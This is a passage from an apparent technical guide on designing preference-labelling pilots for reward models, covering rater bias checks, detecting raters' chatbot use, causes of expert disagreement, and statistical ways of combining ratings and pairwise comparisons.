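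Writing the rule down first matters because a team can steer a pilot toward the option it already prefers in many ways. In the example with ties, a team that prefers ratings could make them win just by dropping the ties.

### Signs that something went wrong

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Order effects | Across all raters, the first answer should win about half the time, since each pair appears in both orders |
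| Preference for length | Compare accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter |
| Overused ties | Look at each rater's share of ties, especially on pairs with a dangerous error |
| Drift, a gradual change in standards | Compare early and late scores for the repeated answers |
| Fatigue | Compare accuracy and time per pair at the start and end of each session |
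| Chatbot use | Log copying, pasting and switching to other windows, and look for raters who make the same mistakes as a popular model |

Fatigue and drift can look alike, but a tired rater recovers after a night's sleep, while one whose standards have drifted doesn't. Fatigue is a real risk in this pilot because, at the invented times, each pharmacist would work for four hours and each layperson for five and a half. The team should split this work into several sessions, but it still needs to choose suitable raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers labelled only 20 texts each to limit fatigue, yet they still agreed less with the original human coders than language models did.

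Most of these checks are more informative about a group than about one person. A rater with no preference for either position will still pick the first answer in at least 20 of 30 pairs about 5% of the time, so two or three people in a group of 54 would look biased by chance. The team should also run each check separately for all four combinations of expertise and format. If only the lay annotators get tired, and only while using the rubric, the result will look like an interaction between the two.

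### Raters who use a chatbot

Chatbot use could distort a crossed pilot in the same way. A lay annotator who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may find an error they would otherwise have missed. If laypeople use chatbots mainly when filling out the tedious rubric, the rubric will seem to help them more than it does.

The best evidence suggests that AI-assisted submissions are rare on at least one platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 research tasks they had done on the platform. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a task at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these. The study could have missed a lot of AI use, since three quarters of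 the workers also used other AI services. However, it recruited only people who used ChatGPT every week, which may have raised its estimate.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer, which Prolific's detection tool doesn't cover. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions had banned AI.

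Suspected AI use varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two platforms in 2025 and flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These figures come from a survey with written answers and only about 50 participants per platform. Fully automated respondents are a separate problem. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, funded by Prolific, that found signs of them in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 survey companies but about 16% from a thirteenth.

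Professionals and paid reviewers use AI too. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors who work on OpenAI's models, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Mercor, which hires such contractors as experts, said it removes anyone it catches doing so. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The pairs with planted errors would quickly expose both habits.

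Some common warning signs of chatbot use are unreliable. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 44 who had noticed chatbot use, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, although the difference was not statistically significant. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce chatbot use, but 29% of the answers from the group that was blocked were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

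Logging is less likely to catch chatbot use in comparisons, because a rater who only has to click A or B has nothing to paste back, and one who photographs the screen leaves no trace. The team can therefore have a few popular chatbots judge the pilot pairs beforehand and note which pairs they get wrong. A lay annotator who catches obscure drug interactions but makes the same mistakes as the chatbots is probably using one.

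Because a few raters do most of the copying from AI models, the team should exclude those raters entirely instead of dropping single labels, then check whether the result changes. On Prolific it might not change much. If three of 54 lay annotators copied every rubric label from a model that was right 90% of the time, the group's accuracy would rise from 72% to 73%.

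## Interpreting disagreement among professionals

Every pair in the pilot has a known better answer, so a rater who picks the other one is wrong. Most real outputs have no answer key, so when two pharmacists disagree about one, either could be right, and asking a third may not settle it. Such disagreement is common. The two screened "experts" in MultiPref disagreed on about half of the items. How the team should respond depends on the cause of the disagreement.

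Answer A about warfarin recommends paracetamol and adds that the user should tell the clinic if they need it for more than a few days. One pharmacist might give this answer 4 out of 5 and another might give it 2.

| Cause | Why the second pharmacist gave a 2 | What a new format can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | They skipped the last sentence | Catch some slips, for instance by showing two answers side by side |
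| Different cut-off | They think as well of the answer as their colleague does, but hardly ever give a 4 | Remove the disagreement, since a comparison has no cut-offs |
| Different knowledge | They don't know that long use of paracetamol can strengthen warfarin, so the last sentence looks like padding | Show where they differ, but not supply the missing fact |
| Different view of good work | They think a chatbot should send people on warfarin to a pharmacist and not name a drug | Show where they differ, but not settle it |

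Collecting more labels averages out accidental errors but does little to resolve other disagreements. If half of all pharmacists think a chatbot should never name a drug, a sample of a hundred will still be split about evenly.

### Eye specialists who agree on the order

Retinopathy of prematurity is an eye disease that can blind premature babies. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the retina's blood vessels are very wide and twisted, because finding it often leads them to treat. They classify eyes as normal, pre-plus or plus.

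In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), six specialists, each with at least ten years of experience with the disease, judged the same 34 images in two ways. When they sorted the images into three categories, the average weighted kappa between pairs of specialists was only 0.27, and the lowest was 0.06. When they instead compared images two at a time and the researchers turned each specialist's choices into a ranking, the average correlation between rankings was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74.

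Different cut-offs would produce this pattern. Suppose five eyes have true severities of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. One doctor calls an eye pre-plus from 3 and plus from 6, while another uses cut-offs of 5 and 8.

| Severity | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal | Normal |
| 4 | Pre-plus | Normal |
| 6 | Plus | Pre-plus |
| 7 | Plus | Pre-plus |
| 9 | Plus | Plus |

Two specialists with different cut-offs can agree on the grades of only two eyes out of five and still choose the same eye as worse in every comparison. In a companion paper, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues found that each of eight specialists had their own cut-offs and applied them consistently. A statistical model based only on which image was graded and who graded it accounted for 82% of the variation in grades on a set of 100 images, and 66% on a harder set of 34. The remaining variation could come from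 slips or from specialists seeing particular images differently.

The jump from 0.27 to 0.84 exaggerates how much comparisons improved agreement, because the first number is a kappa and the second is a correlation. If one doctor's scores are always two points higher than another's, their correlation is 1 but their kappa is low. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning–Derived Quantitative Retinopathy of Prematurity Severity Scale* (Campbell, Kim and colleagues, 2021), five people scored images from 1 to 9, with an average kappa of 0.67 and an average correlation of 0.88. *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022) reports the same two averages for 34 specialists. The choice of statistic therefore explains some of the gap in 2016, but probably not all of it.

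*P Score* (Binenbaum, Stahl and colleagues, 2024) used the same statistic to compare two grading methods. Thirty ophthalmologists graded 150 photographs twice, a week apart, once with the three categories and once by picking the closest of nine reference photographs. The intraclass correlation, here roughly the share of variation in grades that comes from differences between the photographs, rose modestly, from 0.67 with the categories to 0.75 with the reference photographs. This supports showing raters examples of good, average and bad answers before they start, although half of these ophthalmologists belonged to the committee that had developed the reference set.

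Less specialised graders could also rank the images. On the set of 100, rankings by specialists and non-specialists had an average correlation of 0.97. The non-specialists included physicians, and these images were easier to classify, so the result may not hold for laypeople. But a team might be able to have cheaper raters rank the images and pay specialists to set the cut-offs.

A ranking doesn't show which babies need treatment, so somebody has to decide where the cut-off lies. In *An international comparison of retinopathy of prematurity grading performance*, ophthalmologists graded 42 eye examinations. On average, those from the UK found plus disease in 14.1 of them, and those from Australia and New Zealand in 8.5. Individual doctors were fairly consistent in their own grading, so this looks like a difference in cut-offs. It also affected treatment decisions, as the UK group would have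 treated 13.9 cases and the other group 9.4. If both groups had only compared images, the data would not have shown this difference, but it would still have affected which babies were treated. A team that must decide whether an answer is safe to release has the same problem.

Cut-offs are a convenient explanation for disagreement and should be checked against other evidence. One region of Norway had treated unusually many babies, and Austeng and colleagues tested whether its doctors diagnosed plus disease too readily. According to The Ophthalmologist's *ROP Variability Across Norway* (2026), all 15 ophthalmologists in the country who make these treatment decisions took part. They agreed well on clearly normal and clearly diseased eyes and less well near the boundaries. But the centre in the region with the most treatment tended to diagnose plus disease too rarely. The doctors knew about the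 regional gap beforehand, which may have influenced their grading.

### Three psychiatrists and eight criteria

Specialists grading retinas at least agree on what they are looking for, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychiatrists judging chatbots do not. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. Three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session discussing the scales and practising.

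| Criterion | Reliability of one rater | Average, rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
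| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability is again measured by an intraclass correlation, and by a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 are poor. Averaging the ratings of all three psychiatrists raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56.

In interviews after the ratings, rater A put avoiding harm first, rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and rater C stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters followed different clinical philosophies. On this view, the average of their scores doesn't represent any rater's judgment, and longer training would make their ratings more alike without making them more correct.

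The strongest evidence comes from the first criterion, which covers whether a response makes clear what a chatbot can't do and recommends professional help when needed. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. C wanted the response to state outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A required only that it suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

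A and C really do disagree, but the scale made their disagreement look bigger. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral where one is warranted. A response with no disclaimer that stays within bounds and recommends a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have scored such responses on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. The team could have asked separately whether the response says that it comes from an AI, whether it recommends professional help, and whether it diagnoses or prescribes. A and C would probably have given nearly the same answers. They would still disagree about how much a disclaimer matters, but the team would have seen one disagreement about policy instead of 163 pairs of scores that were hard to explain.

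Krippendorff's alpha for this criterion was −0.203. The paper takes this to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low, but a difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders.

The harm scores fit the theory of philosophies badly. In the rubric that the psychiatrists had on screen, a 5 for severity means "No foreseeable harm", so C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the least danger of the three, and B saw the most. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw the most danger, and they describe C as consistently strict because C also gave the lowest scores for quality.

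Much of the low reliability could come from ordinary measurement problems:

- *Strictness.* The statistic counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement, and A gave the highest average on six of the eight criteria. This can't easily explain everything, since reliability was only 0.20 for correctness, where B and C had almost the same average and A was half a point higher.
- *Similar responses.* Many of the harm scores were close to 5. When responses hardly differ, small disagreements are enough to make reliability low, much as kappa is low when nearly every answer passes.
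- *Missing context.* B pointed out that raters have to picture the user and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." A prompt that gave the user's age and living situation might remove some disagreements without changing anyone's philosophy.
- *Slips.* No psychiatrist scored a response twice, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge.

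The paper also emphasises that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. Their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from their mean for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for responses about ADHD. The difference is statistically significant but small. For comparison, scores of 4, 4 and 5 have an average deviation of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.67.

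The study is good evidence that a shared rubric and a training session do not guarantee reliable scores, even from qualified psychiatrists. It shows that the psychiatrists held conflicting views about disclaimers. For the other criteria, their philosophies are one of several possible explanations for the disagreement. The ratings are public, so another researcher could subtract each psychiatrist's average on each criterion and see how much disagreement remains.

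### Working code and business ideas

Differences in taste are easier to study when neither choice is wrong. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs in which both versions were meant to solve the problem. The versions differed in number of comments, division into parts, readability, or efficiency. Three programmers rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). All 73 programmers had computer science degrees and had passed a test on telling such versions apart.

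Two programmers' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If everyone had picked one of the six numbers at random, the average gap would have been 1.94. For pairs that differed in comments, the actual gap was 1.93, so one programmer's rating was almost useless for predicting another's. In one such pair, the second version of a short program had a comment on almost every step. One programmer rated the pair 5 and two rated it 1.

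The programmers may have disagreed because they made different assumptions about the code, rather than because they had fixed and opposite tastes. In a separate survey, 25 programmers said the importance of such qualities depended on the project and the company. A beginner's tutorial needs more comments than a tool for experienced colleagues, and the raters did not know which they were looking at. For efficiency, some may have thought about the worst case and others about the typical case. Telling raters the program's purpose would show how much of their disagreement is about taste.

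Mokhova and colleagues also collected written reasons, but only from programmers who had a slight preference. A team would learn more from reasons for the pairs that were rated both 5 and 1.

A study of business proposals suggests that experts' stated reasons also have limits. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adjusted a small language model to imitate each of nine experts from language technology and the IT industry, who had scored proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. Adding an expert's stated criteria to a description of their professional background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine than using the background alone. For one of the seven, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%.

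The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may not have known exactly how they decide, or may have made up tidy rules. But the researchers tried only one model and one way of editing it, and a better model might have used the same descriptions more effectively.

When the experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are very rough. If experts often change their own scores by a point, a one-point difference between two experts is weak evidence that they hold different views.

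### Texts that divide everyone

Disagreement sometimes comes more from the item than from the raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three PhD students with training in political science and 13 language models classified texts in 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a speech is about taxes. In the seven tasks on which the students agreed most, models matched one student about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% when the other two disagreed. Models and crowdworkers also each disagreed more among themselves on the texts that the students disagreed about.

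The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to ambiguous texts and coding rules. For one task, the students rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the texts again. Krippendorff's alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement might improve less among new raters, because the students had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. The paper also warns that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while lowering validity.

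An item can have a right answer even when every group of raters is split on it. An obscure drug interaction might divide pharmacists, laypeople and models alike, because only some in each group have learned about it. Disagreement between models is an inexpensive way to find items worth a closer look, but a team should check the facts before calling those items ambiguous.

### How to find the cause

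A team can diagnose most disagreements with about 30 items and two or more professionals. The items should include many that the professionals disagreed on and some that they agreed on.

**1. Show each rater the same items again.** A week is a reasonable gap: long enough to forget most scores, but short enough that standards shouldn't have changed much. This also allows a rough division of the disagreement. For two raters,

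$$\text{average squared gap between raters} = (\text{gap between their averages})^2 + \text{slips} + \text{the rest}$$

Slips are measured by the average squared gap between a rater's first and second scores for the same item. Suppose two pharmacists score answers from 1 to 10, and one scores 1 point lower on average. The average squared gap between the two pharmacists' scores is 2.5, and the average squared gap between each pharmacist's own repeated scores is 0.6. Strictness then accounts for 1.0 of the 2.5 (40%), slips for 0.6 (24%) and everything else for 0.9 (36%). With 30 items these shares are imprecise, but they can show which problem to tackle first.

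**2. The team should also have raters compare the answers in pairs**, because "everything else" can still include differences in how they use parts of the scale. It should convert the earlier scores into implied choices and measure agreement the same way for both formats, to avoid the mismatch between kappa and correlation. As in the pilot, the pairs should not be too easy. If raters agree much more often in the direct comparisons, the main problem was that their cut-offs between scores differed.

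**3. Reasons for the remaining disagreements.** Researchers can ask both raters what decided their score, what kind of user they had in mind and what fact would change their mind. The raters can then check any disputed fact in a reliable source. A pharmacist who raises the score after reading about paracetamol and warfarin had a gap in their knowledge. Showing raters only a colleague's opinion is a poorer test, because they may change their score to avoid an argument.

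Jafari and colleagues recommend asking raters to state their approach before they begin, which makes it harder to invent one later that fits the labels. A team can also test the reasons raters give, for example by showing one pharmacist's reasons to a colleague and asking the colleague to predict that pharmacist's choices on ten new pairs. If the predictions are poor, the reasons leave out something important.

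**4. Choose a remedy.**

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters often contradict themselves | Shorten the sessions, give practice with feedback, and collect more labels per item |
| Scores are steady and comparisons agree, but some raters are stricter | Switch to comparisons or add reference examples. If the team needs a pass mark, set it separately |
| A rater changes their mind after checking a fact | Correct the label, then train the rater or send such items to a specialist |
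| Raters were answering different questions or imagining different users | Split the criterion or add the missing details, then collect new labels |
| Raters accept the same facts and the same question but still disagree | Keep both labels, with the reasons and a record of who gave them |

The last row covers raters who weigh the same qualities differently, like the experts who ranked research reports for Hwang and colleagues. The team should try the easier remedies first, because splitting a criterion in two takes an afternoon, while keeping several labels for each answer complicates all later work with the data.

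## Combining labels from different raters and formats

Keeping several labels for a pair preserves real disagreements, but a team still has to decide how much each label should count in training. The labels may also come in different forms, such as choices from laypeople, rubric scores from pharmacists and verdicts from a language model. The simplest way to combine them is to count votes.

Suppose a professional picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and a layperson 60% of the time. If the laypeople's mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 17 of them is also right 80% of the time. But if the worse answer is friendlier in some pairs, and this lowers each layperson's accuracy on those pairs to 45%, the majority vote is right on them only about a third of the time.

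| Lay votes per pair | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a misleading cue | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| 17 | 80% | 34% | 57% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% | 57% |

In the mixed batch, going from 17 votes to 101 costs six times as much and gains nothing, because the losses on misleading pairs cancel the gains on ordinary ones.

Extra votes per pair average out random errors but reinforce errors that many raters share. A 12-to-5 vote could come from either kind of error, so a team needs some pairs with known answers to tell which it is. To fix a shared error, the team has to change the raters, the format or what the raters can look up.

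When professionals and laypeople vote on the same pair, a professional's vote should count more. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. This gives 1.39 for a professional who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for a layperson who is right 60% of the time, so one professional should count as much as 3.4 laypeople. This is consistent with needing 17 laypeople to match one professional, because 17 laypeople split 10.2 to 6.8 on average, a lead of 3.4 votes.

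### A reliability for each rater and format

The Bradley-Terry model can include these differences if the team multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by a reliability, $\beta$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A rater with a $\beta$ of 0 picks at random. One with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks the better answer, and one with a negative $\beta$ tends to pick the worse one. In the plain model, every rater has a $\beta$ of 1.

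We can illustrate this with the invented pilot results for answers about medicines. We assume that the better answer in every pair leads by exactly 1 point, and we convert each rubric score into the choice it implies.

| | Accuracy | Reliability ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay annotators, comparison | 60% | 0.41 |
| Lay annotators, rubric | 72% | 0.94 |
| Pharmacists, comparison | 82% | 1.52 |
| Pharmacists, rubric | 76% | 1.15 |

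Suppose a pharmacist and three laypeople compare answers A and B. The pharmacist picks A, and the laypeople pick B. The evidence for A is $1.52 - 3 \times 0.41 = 0.29$, which gives A a 57% chance of being better, although it lost the vote by 3 to 1. If the three laypeople were replaced by two who favoured B using the rubric, the sum would be $1.52 - 2 \times 0.94 = -0.36$, and A's chance would fall to 41%.

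If the best format depends on the rater, the model must include a separate reliability for each combination of rater group and format. Estimating one number for each rater and one for each format, then multiplying them, takes less work but assumes that a format changes everyone's reliability by the same factor. In this example, the rubric multiplies laypeople's reliability by 2.3 and pharmacists' by 0.76, so no single factor fits both.

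A rater's reliability also changes how strongly their label affects training. If the reward model scores A 1 point above B, a pharmacist's choice of B in a comparison reduces that gap about five times as strongly as a layperson's, because the model uses a 40% error rate for laypeople.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability together with the scores. It starts from an assumption about what raters are usually like, which guards against overfitting when there are many raters. (Two of its authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation.) *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) cites work in which ignoring differences between judges made confidence intervals too narrow around biased estimates.

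Model judges often give probabilities instead of choices. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a "soft" Bradley-Terry model that uses these probabilities directly, after correcting for the order of the answers. For example, a judge might give A a 0.7 chance of winning when A comes first and a 0.4 chance when B comes first, which average to 0.55. People's probabilities can go into the same model once the team has recalibrated them.

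### Estimating reliability without known answers

Pairs with known answers are the safest way to measure reliability. Without them, a team can still learn something from who agrees with whom.

Suppose a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and two laypeople are right 70% of the time, all independently. The pharmacist agrees with each layperson on 66% of pairs, because they are both right on 63% and both wrong on 3%. The laypeople agree with each other on only 58%. Someone who knew nothing but these agreement rates could double each one and subtract 1, which gives 0.32 and 0.16, and then recover the pharmacist's accuracy:

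$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16}}\right) = 0.9$$

The usual method for larger datasets comes from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each pair.
2. Score each rater against the provisional answers. The result is a table, called a confusion matrix, of how often the rater gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.
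3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this to preference data. It measures each rater's reliability as their average accuracy over the possible true labels, and drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie.

The method fails when raters share a bias. Suppose the two laypeople both like friendly answers, so they agree on 80% of pairs instead of 58%, although each is still right 70% of the time. The same arithmetic then gives estimates of 71% for the pharmacist's accuracy and 89% for each layperson's. Adding a language model as a fourth rater could make this worse, since the model judges tested on MultiPref agreed more with ordinary crowdworkers than with the screened "experts".

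Agreement also looks the same whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. The method has to assume they are usually right, which is risky for questions about drug interactions that most laypeople miss.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment* argues that its scores do not unfairly penalise people who label many ambiguous pairs, but that protection seems partial at best. When the method assigns A and B equal probability, it counts either choice as half right, which pulls the rater's score towards 50%. According to *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, later models by Raykar and colleagues and by Whitehill and colleagues estimate each item's difficulty as well as each rater's competence.

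Sometimes no method can recover what the team wants to know from the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator. If half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. However, B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the raters in the second. If each rater judges only one pair, the data from the two populations look identical. Asking raters to rank all three answers would distinguish them.

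The method of combining labels may matter little when the raters are good. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of combining labels from six language models, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. The choice of method hardly affected accuracy when the models had good instructions, but it mattered more when the instructions were poor.

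### When reliability depends on the task

Early evidence for giving each format its own reliability came from research on robots. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated people teaching a program a goal on a grid of coloured squares by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes, or stopping the program partway. Ghosal and colleagues estimated a separate $\beta$ for each kind of feedback instead of setting all three to 1, as was usual. They based these estimates on a few trials in which the person's goal was already known, much as a team might use pairs with known answers.

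The estimates helped most when the simulated people made many mistakes. Overestimating a person's reliability did more harm than underestimating it, because the program then gave too much weight to the person's errors. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were reliable, and comparisons were when they were unreliable. An unreliable person who can take any route will often take one that reveals little about the goal, and asking for a choice between two well-chosen routes leaves less room for that. This interaction between rater and format comes from a simulation, and it involves a format that has no direct equivalent in judging text.

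A study with seven real users gave similar results. Estimating reliability helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls, and did no harm with comparisons. But it did not help with simulated people who were too optimistic, because a single $\beta$ describes how noisy people's choices are, while optimism pushes those choices in a particular direction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later described six kinds of feedback, including ratings and corrections, in one mathematical framework.

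The same rater can also be more reliable on some questions than on others. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) tested this with four simulated teachers, each reliable in one area and unreliable elsewhere. A program learned two movement tasks from the teachers' comparisons.

| | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher for each question | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
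| Most reliable teacher for each question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

(These are average final scores over five runs, with standard deviations.)

Choosing the right teacher more than tripled the walking score. The difference in pole-balancing scores is less certain because they varied so much between runs. The program also had each teacher's exact reliability on each question, which no real team has, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) cites several later methods meant to estimate reliability from the labels.

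In the experiment, there were also questions that no teacher could answer well because the two options came from different areas. For example, there may be no lawyer who can judge whether a memo on tax is better than a memo on employment law. Restricting the questions to similar options improved the walking score slightly but reduced the pole-balancing score, possibly because too many of the questions were then uninformative.

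### When comparing beats scoring

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a team should always collect scores, which contain more detail than choices, and work out the choices later. Each of its seven experiments randomly assigned 100 Mechanical Turk workers either to compare items or to give each item a number, then turned the numbers into implied choices.

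| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
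| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

(The last two tasks have no right answers, so "errors" means disagreements between workers.)

In every task, comparing two items was faster than scoring each one. It was also more accurate, by at least 3 points, in four of the five tasks that had right answers. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each in their head and subtracting. Part of the time saved probably comes from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

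A choice still throws away the size of the difference, so it has to be less noisy than a score to be worth collecting. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the threshold is easy to work out. Let $\sigma$ be the typical random error in a rater's sense of the difference when they compare, and $s$ the random error in the difference between their two scores. After $n$ judgments of the pair, the estimated gap has a variance of $\pi\sigma^2/2n$ from comparisons and $s^2/n$ from scores. Comparing is therefore better when

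$$\sigma < \sqrt{2/\pi}\; s \approx 0.8\,s$$

In other words, comparing has to reduce the noise by at least 20%. If every pair in a task had the same true gap, the error rates would imply a reduction of 39% for circles, well above the threshold, and 20% for spelling mistakes, right at it. When Shah and colleagues combined the answers of five workers at a time, the two formats were about equally accurate for spelling mistakes. Comparisons were more accurate for piano notes and much more accurate for distances between cities, even though the error rates for distances were close. Some workers may have guessed every distance too high or too low, which would distort an average of scores but not affect comparisons.

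Shah and colleagues also proved a more general result for many items. With $n$ judgments of $d$ items, the average error scales with $n$ and $d$ in the same way for both formats. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each one is and how widely the items vary in quality, not on $n$ or $d$. If $\sigma_c$ is the noise in a single score, comparing is better when $\sigma_c^2 > b_u\sigma^2$ and scoring is better when $\sigma_c^2 < b_\ell\sigma^2$, where $b_u$ and $b_\ell$ depend only on $\sigma$ and the range of quality.

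These guarantees are too loose to use directly. The constants in an earlier version, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), imply that even in the best case, a score must be about nine times as noisy as a comparison before the theorem guarantees that comparing is better. For the theorem to guarantee that scoring is better, a score must have less than a seventieth of a comparison's noise. The 2014 paper's practical advice is more helpful than these thresholds. It recommends measuring the noise in both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

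A team should do this separately for professionals and laypeople. If professionals give steadier scores because they know the usual range of quality, the same rule could lead the team to use scores from professionals and comparisons from laypeople. This is a prediction, because the experiments used only crowdworkers.

The choice of format also depends on the goal. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found that separate scores ranked language models more reliably overall but could underrate a strong model that made rare, serious errors. Pairwise comparisons were good at identifying strong models with low scores, but needed more data when ties were common.

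### Using ratings and comparisons together

A team can use more than one format. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the ratings and comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, the models' overall scores were close, but the results by category differed more.

| Trained on | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
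| Comparisons | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Plain comparisons did best on reasoning and worst on safety and hard chat, where the model has to tell a great answer from a good one. Adding plain comparisons to the model trained on ratings lowered its overall score to 92.7, while adding weighted ones raised it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

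That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence doesn't allow a very precise conclusion. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score of 93 has a standard error of roughly half a point. The same annotators also used both formats, which probably made the labels more alike.

In early experiments, choices inferred from ratings were poor training data for a comparison model, so they are safer for measuring accuracy in a pilot than for training. Setting a pass mark requires ratings, because the model trained only on ratings gave scores from about 0 to 4 with a fixed meaning. The best model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 that were meaningful only relative to other answers to the same prompt.

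*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary average item. An answer gets a good rating if it beats that item. The model learns the item's position on the scale but uses the same item for every rating, so a team with strict and lenient raters would need to add a separate one for each rater.

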